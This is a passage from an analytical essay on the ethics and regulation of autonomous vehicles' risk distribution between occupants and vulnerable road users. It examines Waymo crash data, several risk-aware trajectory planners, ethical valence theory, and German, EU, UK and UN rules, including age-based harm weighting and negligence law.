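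An outside study reached a similar overall result but offered much less evidence on people on foot or on two wheels. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

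| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The poor figure for cyclists is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, while Waymo drove in only part of each. In the San Francisco area, for example, the human rate includes Oakland and other nearby places, where there may be fewer cyclists per mile driven. Waymo's later and larger record is better evidence about cyclists, although it comes from the company and counts only crashes with injuries.

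Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their driverless crashes were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the Waymo. An empty car has no passenger to injure, which lowers the number of injury crashes between vehicles but doesn't protect pedestrians. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

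### A safer total and a riskier pavement

Total risk can fall while one group's risk rises, which Koopman and Widen call risk transfer. They quote an example from Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests that this may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

A moderate priority weight doesn't explain why people reject the change, because a pedestrian's death would have to count more than ten times as much as an occupant's for the change to come out worse. People who reject it probably hold something closer to the rule in a European Commission ethics report that no group's risk may rise. Following that rule strictly would mean giving up 1,000 lives to save 100. The rule is much more persuasive when the developer could protect the pedestrians at a reasonable cost and still save most of the occupants, and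 Koopman and Widen expect the public to object most strongly in cases like that.

Waymo's figures show no such transfer of harm to vulnerable road users as a whole. These road users were involved in about 20% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark and 13% of Waymo's. If the cars had protected their passengers at the expense of people outside, the share should have been higher for Waymo than for the benchmark.

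An average can also hide the cause of an improvement. Koopman and Widen describe a case they call a risk subsidy, in which a new car has automatic emergency braking that prevents many crashes and a computer driver that causes some extra ones. The car is still safer than the average vehicle on the road, which is older and lacks the braking system, but it would be safer still with a human driver. Pedestrians would then bear a risk that doesn't show up in the comparison.

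Insurance data suggest that better vehicles don't account for most of Waymo's reduction in injury claims. In a study of 25 million miles described on Waymo's safety page, the company had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent-model vehicles. If better vehicles were the main reason, the second figure should have been much lower.

Rates per mile also leave out how far the cars drive. Robotaxis travel extra miles between passengers, and pedestrians are exposed to those miles too. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, which understates its case. If robotaxis replace human-driven trips and have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would need to drive about 5.6 times as far to cause as many. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip puts another car on the road,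 which adds some risk for pedestrians however well the car drives.

These results apply only to Waymo. Other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their crash rates. They counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether Cruise's cars shifted risk onto people in the street.

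### Waiting for rare injuries

Crashes that injure people outside vehicles are rare, so evidence about them builds up slowly. An earlier version of Waymo's figures covered 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Over the next 50.7 million miles, the company recorded one more injury crash with a pedestrian, two more with motorcyclists and none with cyclists.

Small crash counts can show a large improvement in safety but not a small decline. Human drivers would have had about 65 injury crashes with cyclists over the distance Waymo's cars drove, so Waymo's 9 is clearly better. If another company's cars were 20% more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers, they would have about 78 such crashes over the same distance. But chance alone can easily move a count of 65 up or down by 16, so the company could shift that much risk onto cyclists for hundreds of millions of miles without its crash record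 clearly showing it.

Differences in death rates take even longer to detect. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, the same test for pedestrian deaths takes about 1.1 billion miles. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that distance in roughly four more years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. One pedestrian death in that time would raise the requirement to about 1.75 billion miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

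By then, the company will have changed its software many times, so the early miles may be weak evidence about the cars on the road. Every car in a fleet also runs much the same software. Koopman and Widen warn that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdraws it, which a forecast based on years of independent accidents would not account for.

Smaller groups are harder to assess than pedestrians as a whole. Seven injury crashes are too few to show whether Waymo protects children or wheelchair users as well as it protects other adults. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. These incidents don't count as injury crashes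 unless the car hits a child, so regulators who want to protect children would have to track illegal passes as well as injuries.

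## Dividing risk between occupants and people outside the car

A car's planner shifts small amounts of risk from one group to another on every trip, but these shifts take years to show up in crash records. For example, a car passing a cyclist can move towards the middle of the road, which gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's occupants closer to oncoming traffic. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) therefore counts lane position, following distance and the space left around pedestrians as ethical choices. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds that human drivers won't be able to oversee these choices.

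### Small shifts over many trips

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 200 million times a year. When its cars keep to the middle of the lane, one pass in 10 million ends in a collision with the cyclist and one in 10 million in a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so there are 20 collisions of each kind a year. An engineer then moves the cars slightly towards the kerb. Collisions with cyclists rise to 25 and collisions with oncoming vehicles fall to 10.

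The cyclist's risk on each pass rises by one in 40 million, which nobody would notice, but over a year the cars hit five more cyclists. The new position makes cyclists less safe while reducing collisions overall. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) starts from the point that everyone agrees autonomous cars should save lives, but that agreement doesn't settle this choice.

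Goodall gives an example from a patent, in which a car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving towards the small car makes the road safer overall, since hitting it would probably do less damage. Over millions of miles, though, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having agreed to it. Similarly, if automated cars leave more room behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, they may hit small, cheap cars more often, and the owners of those cars may have low incomes.

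Goodall reproduces a Google patent that assigns numbers to such risks. In the patent's example, a car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic lights, and the planner must decide whether to change lanes for a better view. The planner multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, being hit by an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and interfering with a planned right turn 50. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts five times as much as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, but interfering with the turn counts as much as a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, a risk few people would take to keep the turn. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match anything in use.

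Official figures allow a more careful trade-off between an occupant's time and a cyclist's safety. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values from 2015 of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of travel time. At those rates, waiting behind a cyclist for ten seconds costs a lone passenger about 4 cents. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the cyclist's risk of death by at least four in a billion. With three passengers, the reduction must be at least about twelve in a billion, so the cyclist gets less protection from a fuller car.

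Goodall doubts that this arithmetic should apply at high probabilities. People don't use the value of a statistical life to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, so he suggests making the value rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Under that rule, a 50% chance of killing one person would count as much worse than 50 separate 1% chances.

### A planner that estimates everyone's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes the division of risk explicit. At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and calculates a cost for each one in the best level available. The car then follows the trajectory with the lowest cost.

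A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them. The planner estimates the probability with a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. It estimates the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two statistical models of serious injury fitted to US crash data. One model covers people inside a vehicle, and the other covers pedestrians, cyclists and others who are not.

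Both models depend on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, this is

B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × their relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 5 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3, so the planner already gives the cyclist a harm weight. By design, the models exclude personal characteristics such as age and sex, so they don't account for the extra frailty of an elderly pedestrian.

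The planner has to reduce each person's risk along a trajectory to one number. It uses the highest risk at any single moment, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. This avoids counting one possible collision many times, but driving very close to a cyclist for ten seconds then counts no more than coming equally close for an instant.

The developer also sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car can't overtake when it has a valid alternative, such as staying behind. Below the maximum, the planner weighs risk against progress and comfort, so a faster trip can justify some extra risk to the cyclist. If no valid trajectory remains, the planner minimizes risk alone. The maximum can't be zero in practice, because every trajectory carries some risk and the car would hardly move. Geisslinger and colleagues don't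 propose a value and leave how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility to public debate.

### Total risk, equality and the worst off

The cost of a trajectory's risks combines four principles:

w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts. The published equation mistakenly repeats the total-risk term at the end, but the accompanying text shows that the last term should be the responsibility term.

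These principles can lead to different judgements of the same manoeuvre. Suppose trajectory A passes close to a cyclist, while trajectory B moves towards oncoming traffic. The risks below are in arbitrary units and already include injury severity.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 2 | 6 |
| Cyclist's risk | 8 | 5 |
| Total risk | 10 | 11 |
| Difference in risk | 6 | 1 |
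| Highest individual risk | 8 | 6 |
| Total if the cyclist's risk counts 1.5 times | 14 | 13.5 |

A has the lower total risk. B divides the risk more equally, and it is also better under priority to the worst off, if that means whoever bears the highest risk. Compared with A, B adds 4 units to the occupant's risk and removes 3 from the cyclist's, so B has the lower weighted total when the cyclist's risk counts more than 4/3 times as much as the occupant's. This would be a priority weight, because the risks already account for the cyclist's fragility.

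Equality and priority to the worst off protect whoever is in more danger, which won't always be the cyclist. If the two people's risks are swapped, the occupant has a risk of 8 and the cyclist 2 under A, while the occupant has a risk of 5 and the cyclist 6 under B. Both principles still favour B, although it triples the cyclist's risk. Any cyclist weight above 1 favours A. People who think bystanders have a stronger claim because they didn't choose the ride therefore need to give the cyclist's risk extra weight instead of relying on equality.

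The equality term can also make someone worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose two trajectories both put a risk of 6 on the cyclist, but the first puts 2 on the occupant and the second puts 6. The average risk is 4 for the first and 6 for the second, and the difference is 4 for the first and 0 for the second. If both terms have a weight of 1 and nothing else differs, the weighted total is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. The planner picks the second because its total is lower, which triples the occupant's risk without helping the cyclist. This levelling down can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. The developer can prevent it by first discarding any trajectory that raises someone's risk relative to another trajectory without lowering anyone else's.

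Geisslinger and colleagues' version of priority to the worst off depends only on the size of the greatest possible harm, not its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9 counts as worse than a one-in-100 chance of a harm of 0.8, although the second carries almost 9,000 times the risk. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the whole term to compensate for omitting probability, but it doesn't change which of the two counts as worse. This seems a poor guide to ordinary driving, where almost every trajectory has some tiny chance of killing somebody.

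### Less weight for whoever caused the risk

The responsibility term gives a person's risk less weight the more responsible they are for it. Each person gets a value *r* that is at least 0 and less than 1. An *r* of 0.3 removes 30% of their risk from the total.

Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules, which the planner checks by calculating the area that each road user could legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner may assign responsibility for it to that road user. The second is having room to avoid a crash, as when a driver runs into the car in front. The third is driving a motor vehicle at all, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. In the example, an *r* above 0.25 for the occupant makes total risk favour B, as does a cyclist weight above 4/3.

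This gives pedestrians and cyclists modest priority for a reason other than frailty, but the same term can also reduce the weight they get. If a pedestrian who crosses illegally has an *r* of 0.5, her risk counts half as much, even though the car can't tell whether she is to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this limitation. They also hope the term will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop, though it is unlikely to discourage young children or anyone else who doesn't know the rule.

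The responsibility formula needs a correction before anyone uses it. As printed, the equations divide total risk, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the total. An *r* of 0.6 would leave a weight of −0.1, and the planner would rate a plan as better for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit, so they presumably intended to divide both terms.

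### Fairer risk, similar injuries

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested, but left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

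Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. The risk to the car's occupants was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for vulnerable road users. These road users still faced more risk than the occupants because a collision would injure them more.

In simulated accidents, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but accident harm is a more independent test than the planner's risk estimates, because the planner chose trajectories to reduce those estimates. Lower estimates mainly show that the optimisation worked, and don't show that the planner would injure fewer cyclists.

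### Learning the division by trial and error

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) trains a driving agent called EthicAR with the same costs for total risk, equality and greatest harm, but without the responsibility term. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The reward covers ordinary goals such as speed, progress and arrival. Training also limits the expected total of the ethical costs. While the agent is over the limit, training raises the penalty for risk, and lowers it once the agent is safely under. The developer therefore chooses how much risk to allow, and training determines how heavily to weight risk against progress.

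The agent trained on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public dataset. Because dangerous moments were rare, Li and Okhrin had it replay informative experiences more often. They then tested two versions on 75 new scenarios. One limited everyone's risk, and the selfish version limited only the car's. The table gives average risks, and a lower cost limit is stricter.

| Cost limit | Car's risk, selfish | Car's risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
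|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

The ethical version put less risk on other people at every limit. Li and Okhrin also conclude that considering others makes the car itself safer, but in these results that was true only at the two stricter limits. The risks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around the ethical version's average of 0.071.

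Much of the benefit to others came from avoiding collisions, regardless of whose risk the agent considered. Li and Okhrin also trained three versions of a simpler agent. The risk to others was 0.398 when the agent ignored risk, 0.164 when it considered only its own, and 0.158 when it considered everyone's. A collision involves at least two parties, so a car that avoids one to reduce its own risk usually protects the other party too.

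The ethical costs didn't reliably reduce the risk to others without the rest of the method. When Li and Okhrin removed the agent's memory of recent events, the ethical version put more risk on others than the selfish one at all three limits. The same happened at two of the three limits when they removed the extra replay. They take this as a sign of ineffective training. A company that said it had trained its cars with such costs would still have to show that the cars put less risk on anyone.

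Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in the ethical cost and mention extra weight for vulnerable ones as an option. But their ordinary reward deducts 15 points for hitting a vulnerable road user and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A collision also ends the run, so the agent loses the 25 points it would have received for arriving. If we ignore the smaller rewards along the way, hitting a cyclist leaves the agent 40 points worse off and hitting a vehicle 35, a ratio of about 1.14 rather than 1.5. In the example of the two trajectories, that would not be enough to favour B.

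In one test scenario, which resembles that example, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent trained without ethical costs steered to one side and tried to overtake, leaving the cyclist very little room. Its time to collision became infinite as soon as it was no longer heading straight for the cyclist, so that measure didn't reflect how close it came. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, as most people would want. But this is one scenario that Li and Okhrin selected, and their average for others' risk combines cyclists and pedestrians with people in vehicles, so the results don't show how much safer vulnerable road users were overall.

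### When the other person can't see the car

Two road users may also know different amounts about each other. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, give the example of an automated car overtaking through another driver's blind spot. The car can predict the other vehicle well, but the other driver can't predict the car. They argue that a planner should estimate the risk from both positions, and criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for using only the automated car's. The criticism is fair about uncertainty, but their claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in severity seems wrong, since its harm models give a cyclist and an occupant different values.

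One study tested three planners in 683 scenarios. The egoistic planner minimised risk to the car, the altruistic one minimised risk to everyone else, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk because it put so much risk on the car.

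Ignoring the occupants altogether can therefore be a bad way to protect people, even for someone who wants to give outsiders priority. But the percentages don't show how much one group's risk rose for each reduction in the other's, because an 8% increase in a large risk can be bigger than a 20% cut in a small one. The scenarios covered a junction, a merge and a highway, and the examples that Tolksdorf and colleagues describe involve only vehicles, so the figures may not apply to cyclists.

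The collective planner also drove more assertively when it assumed that others could predict its movements. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but waited for a larger gap when their uncertainty was higher. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these levels of uncertainty by hand. On a real road, the car would have to estimate what other people had noticed. If it wrongly assumed that a pedestrian had seen it, it could take too little care around her.

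### Ranking people's claims to safety

Ethical valence theory builds priority for some people into the car's decisions. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting them. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

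The sample ranking by Evans and colleagues puts young pedestrians first, followed by elderly pedestrians, young passengers, elderly passengers, adult pedestrians and finally adult passengers. Pedestrians therefore do not always rank above passengers. Evans and colleagues recognise that age could be counted twice, because older people are more easily injured and age also affects their rank. They also accept that such rankings discriminate between people and conflict with prominent ethical guidelines.

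In this version, the theory applies only when every available action would cause harm or break a traffic rule. Evans and colleagues work through a case in which a car carrying a child and two adults must hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. They compare two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked person unless the passengers' risk is severe. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless the risk to someone of higher rank is severe.

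| Profile | Car travelling at 54 km/h | Car travelling at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the young pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the young pedestrian |

The "altruistic" car spares the pedestrian at the lower speed but hits them at 54 km/h, when they are much more likely to die. At 54 km/h every option counts as severe, so the car switches to minimising its passengers' harm. Evans and colleagues designed the profile for passengers who would accept some injury for others but not death or serious disability, which is a reasonable limit on what passengers should have to accept. But they generally call a collision severe once the chance of serious injury reaches 10%, which in a head-on crash corresponds to a change in speed of 28 km/h. Just above that speed, the car could hit a child to spare its passengers a risk of serious injury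 of about one in ten.

A weight avoids this sudden switch because the car's choice depends on how much each person would be harmed. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) adds weights based on valence and extends the theory to ordinary driving. The planner multiplies the penalty for approaching or hitting each road user by that person's weight, so it gives a cyclist with a high weight more room or slows the car down. When a collision is unavoidable, one of the paper's rules minimises total expected harm, with each person's harm multiplied by their weight. Expected harm already includes physical vulnerability, so the valence acts as a priority weight.

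They also offer a rule inspired by Rawls, which minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It forbids the car to break traffic rules or endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving onto the pavement. The 2020 version put avoiding harm ahead of traffic rules, so it could let a car cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, which the newer rule forbids even if the other lane is empty.

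Evans and colleagues do not set the weights, but suggest finding them from standard cases in which people agree on the right outcome. If people prefer B in the example of the two trajectories, the cyclist's weight must be above 4/3. A cautious trajectory might cut the cyclist's risk from 4 to 2 but raise the occupant's from 2 to 8. That is worthwhile only if the cyclist's weight is above 3, so if people also reject this trajectory, the weight must be between 4/3 and 3. Narrowing the range further would require cases where the choice is closer, and people are less likely to agree on those.

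## Who sets the numbers

Evans and colleagues would base the cyclist's weight on public agreement. Lawmakers and courts can also set such weights, or at least limit them, and penalise a company that ignores them.

### What German law forbids

Germany went first when its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development and the president of the country's main automobile club, but none represented a pedestrian or cyclist organisation.

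The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set 20 rules. Under these rules, regulators may license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers, and the cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a car can't avoid an accident, it must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. It may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

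The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It argues that such programming is acceptable if it reduces everyone's risk equally, because it was then also in the victims' interest before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Yet it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can only choose how many die. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds this passage confused, and the criticism has some merit.

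Taken literally, the condition of equal reductions is also too strict. Waymo's cars reduced injury crashes with pedestrians more than they reduced most other types of injury crash, so both groups gained, but not equally. It would be more sensible to require that nobody's risk rises, which would still rule out Goodall's example of fewer deaths overall but more among pedestrians.

Parliament turned some of these rules into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics. The notes to the government's bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 19/27439*) give age, sex, and physical or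 mental constitution as examples, and an English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) repeats them. Because the German clause refers to endangering lives, it appears to cover a risk of death as well as certain death.

The Act left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims. The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not expressly prohibit quantitative assessments. According to Kirchmair, the law also doesn't require the car to save the larger number of people.

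Under a 2022 decree, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's must not treat the others' protection as less important. A pedestrian's life must therefore have at least as much weight as an occupant's. The decree sets no upper limit, so a weight of 1 and a weight of 3 would both seem to comply. However, the commission denies that occupants have a general duty to sacrifice themselves, which counts against a very high weight. Kirchmair objects that manufacturers still have a great deal of freedom, and argues that rules for software will eventually need to include numbers.

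The Act also defines the safe state that a car must enter when it can't continue. The text that parliament adopted, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires the car to stop in the safest place possible, to give occupants, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. The definition doesn't rank the three groups, although the safest stop for the occupants may not be the safest for a cyclist behind them.

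### A fair share of the remaining risk

An expert group appointed by the European Commission went further in 2020. Besides its rule that no category of road user may face greater risk than with human drivers, it recommended using automated cars to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of the harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffered disproportionately, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if other people got less. Total harm to those other people could not rise above its current level.

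A hypothetical city shows what this could permit. Car occupants there spend ten times as many hours on the road as cyclists. These are the yearly deaths with human drivers and with two designs of automated car.

| | Occupant deaths | Cyclist deaths | Total | Cyclists' death rate per hour, relative to occupants' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 50 | 150 | 5 times |
| Design 1 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 12.5 times |
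| Design 2 | 40 | 15 | 55 | 3.75 times |

Both designs make both groups safer than they are now, but only Design 2 reduces the inequality. Compared with Design 1, it results in 20 more occupant deaths and 10 fewer cyclist deaths, so choosing it makes sense only if a cyclist's death counts at least twice as much as an occupant's. The expert group denied that giving cyclists more room would place a greater value on their safety, and described it as correcting an inequality that human drivers had partly caused. That may be a good reason to give cyclists' deaths more weight, but choosing Design 2 still requires doing so.

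The group applied its safety requirement to each new model and software update, so a company could not use a good average to make up for a bad update. It also wanted evidence that cars could reliably detect the people they were supposed to protect. Many of the detectors described earlier would fail this condition for children. For dilemmas, the group expected acceptable behaviour to emerge from the general rules for distributing risk and, as Kirchmair observes, declined to give a solution for every case.

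The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, thought the comparison with human drivers was too weak. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, it said the standard should be at least that of most safe drivers on today's roads. A stricter baseline would also narrow the choice in the example, because Design 2 would fail if regulators allowed no more than 30 occupant deaths.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires less. The transport secretary must issue a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without. Neither aim covers how the remaining harm is divided, so the principles would have to do so. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

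UN rules also concentrate on preventing collisions. Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the main conflict between people inside and outside cars hardly arises. A UN working party agreed a broader draft regulation in January 2026. The draft's general standard is a competent and careful human driver, which doesn't weight one group's injuries against another's.

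| Rule | Less total harm? | Fair distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Yes | Partly: no ranking by personal features, no sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| German Act and decree, 2021–22 | Yes | Partly: no ranking by personal characteristics, no preference for occupants |
| EU expert group, 2020 | Yes | Yes: no group worse off, and smaller inequalities |
| UK Act, 2024 | Yes | Not specified |
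| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, by preventing collisions | Not specified |

The EU group comes closest to asking for both, but its recommendations are only advice. The German rules are binding, but they mostly prohibit certain weights and don't specify which of the remaining weights to use.

### When accuracy requires age

The German ban on using personal characteristics conflicts with accurate harm weights. The injury model in *EPSM* implies that a developer who wants to minimise expected deaths should weight a 70-year-old pedestrian almost seven times as heavily as a 30-year-old at 50 km/h.

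Suppose a car can't stop. One path has a 20% chance of hitting a 70-year-old, and the other has a 60% chance of hitting a 30-year-old. Both collisions would happen at 50 km/h.

| Path | Chance of collision | Chance of death if hit | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the 70-year-old | 20% | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| Towards the 30-year-old | 60% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

A car that took age into account would steer towards the younger person, while one that assumed everyone was equally fragile would steer towards the older person because a collision would be less likely. In 100 such emergencies, ignoring age would lead to about two more deaths. It would also prevent many collisions, so counting injuries as well could change the comparison.

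The commission's supporters can reply that the calculation treats people as interchangeable. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, warns that letting algorithms decide who lives or dies could be understood as endorsing the unequal worth of human lives. A harm weight for frailty doesn't express that view, because it measures danger, not worth. But once software estimates age, developers have to decide how to use it. If the 70-year-old has 15 years left to live and the 30-year-old has 50, counting years of life instead of deaths cuts the older person's weight from almost seven times the younger's to about twice. Someone who thinks the young deserve priority would cut it further. A ban avoids that argument but gives up some accuracy.

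This objection seems weaker against weighting by type of road user, but the difference is smaller than it looks. People are pedestrians for only part of the day, the car can usually recognise them as pedestrians without guessing at private characteristics, and the lack of a vehicle body isn't part of anyone's physical constitution. However, most people also pass through both youth and old age, just as most both walk and ride, and fragile bones raise the risk of death as directly as the lack of a car door does. If physical relevance were enough to justify a weight, it would justify weighting for fragile bones as well as for the lack of a vehicle body.

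A developer could treat wheelchair users as a type of road user, like cyclists, but a court might see a weight for them as based on physical constitution. The EU expert group suggested that cars might drive more cautiously around wheelchair users, young children and people with impaired sight. This would conflict with the German ban if the ban applied to all driving.

German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake for children, older people and people who need help. According to the notes to the 2021 bill, an autonomous car must follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers. German law therefore requires the car to consider age in ordinary driving, but forbids it to do so when it must endanger one life or another.

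That distinction is reasonable because slowing down for an elderly man only delays other people by a few seconds, whereas steering towards a younger person puts that person's life at risk. But the boundary is hard to find, because a car manages risk continuously and there may be no exact moment when a dilemma begins. A car that moves half a metre away from an older pedestrian and towards a younger one has already shifted a small risk of death from one to the other.

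Training weights raise the same problem less visibly. Extra weight on missed older pedestrians is easy to defend if the detector finds more of them without missing more of anyone else. If it finds fewer young adults as a result, the developer has moved risk from one age group to another, though before any emergency arose. Section 1e doesn't mention training, so it is unclear whether a German court would object. A single weight for all pedestrians is legally safer, and the developer can still test recall by age to check that older people and children aren't missed more often.

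### What a careful company would spend

Negligence law approaches the weights through money. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner of a barge should have kept someone aboard, after the barge broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss.

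Suppose a better night camera costs $100 per car and prevents one pedestrian death for every 50,000 cars. At the US government's 2015 value of $9.4 million for preventing a death, P × L is $188, so leaving out the camera would be negligent. If the camera prevented one death for every 200,000 cars, P × L would be $47 and the company could leave the camera out.

For a single stop, the formula gives the 1/*r* threshold derived earlier, where *r* is how many times worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop hard. Negligence law thus supports a harm weight, but the formula contains no priority weight, because it counts a loss of a given size equally whoever suffers it.

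It also doesn't specify how to measure the loss. Damages for a death often depend on lost earnings. If a surgeon's family would receive $8 million and a retired cleaner's $1 million, a company that used expected damages for L would spend eight times as much to protect the surgeon. US regulators avoid this by using one value for every death. On frailty, negligence law has the opposite effect to the German clause. Courts in common-law countries generally make a negligent defendant pay for the whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile, so a company has a financial reason to take more care where many older people walk.

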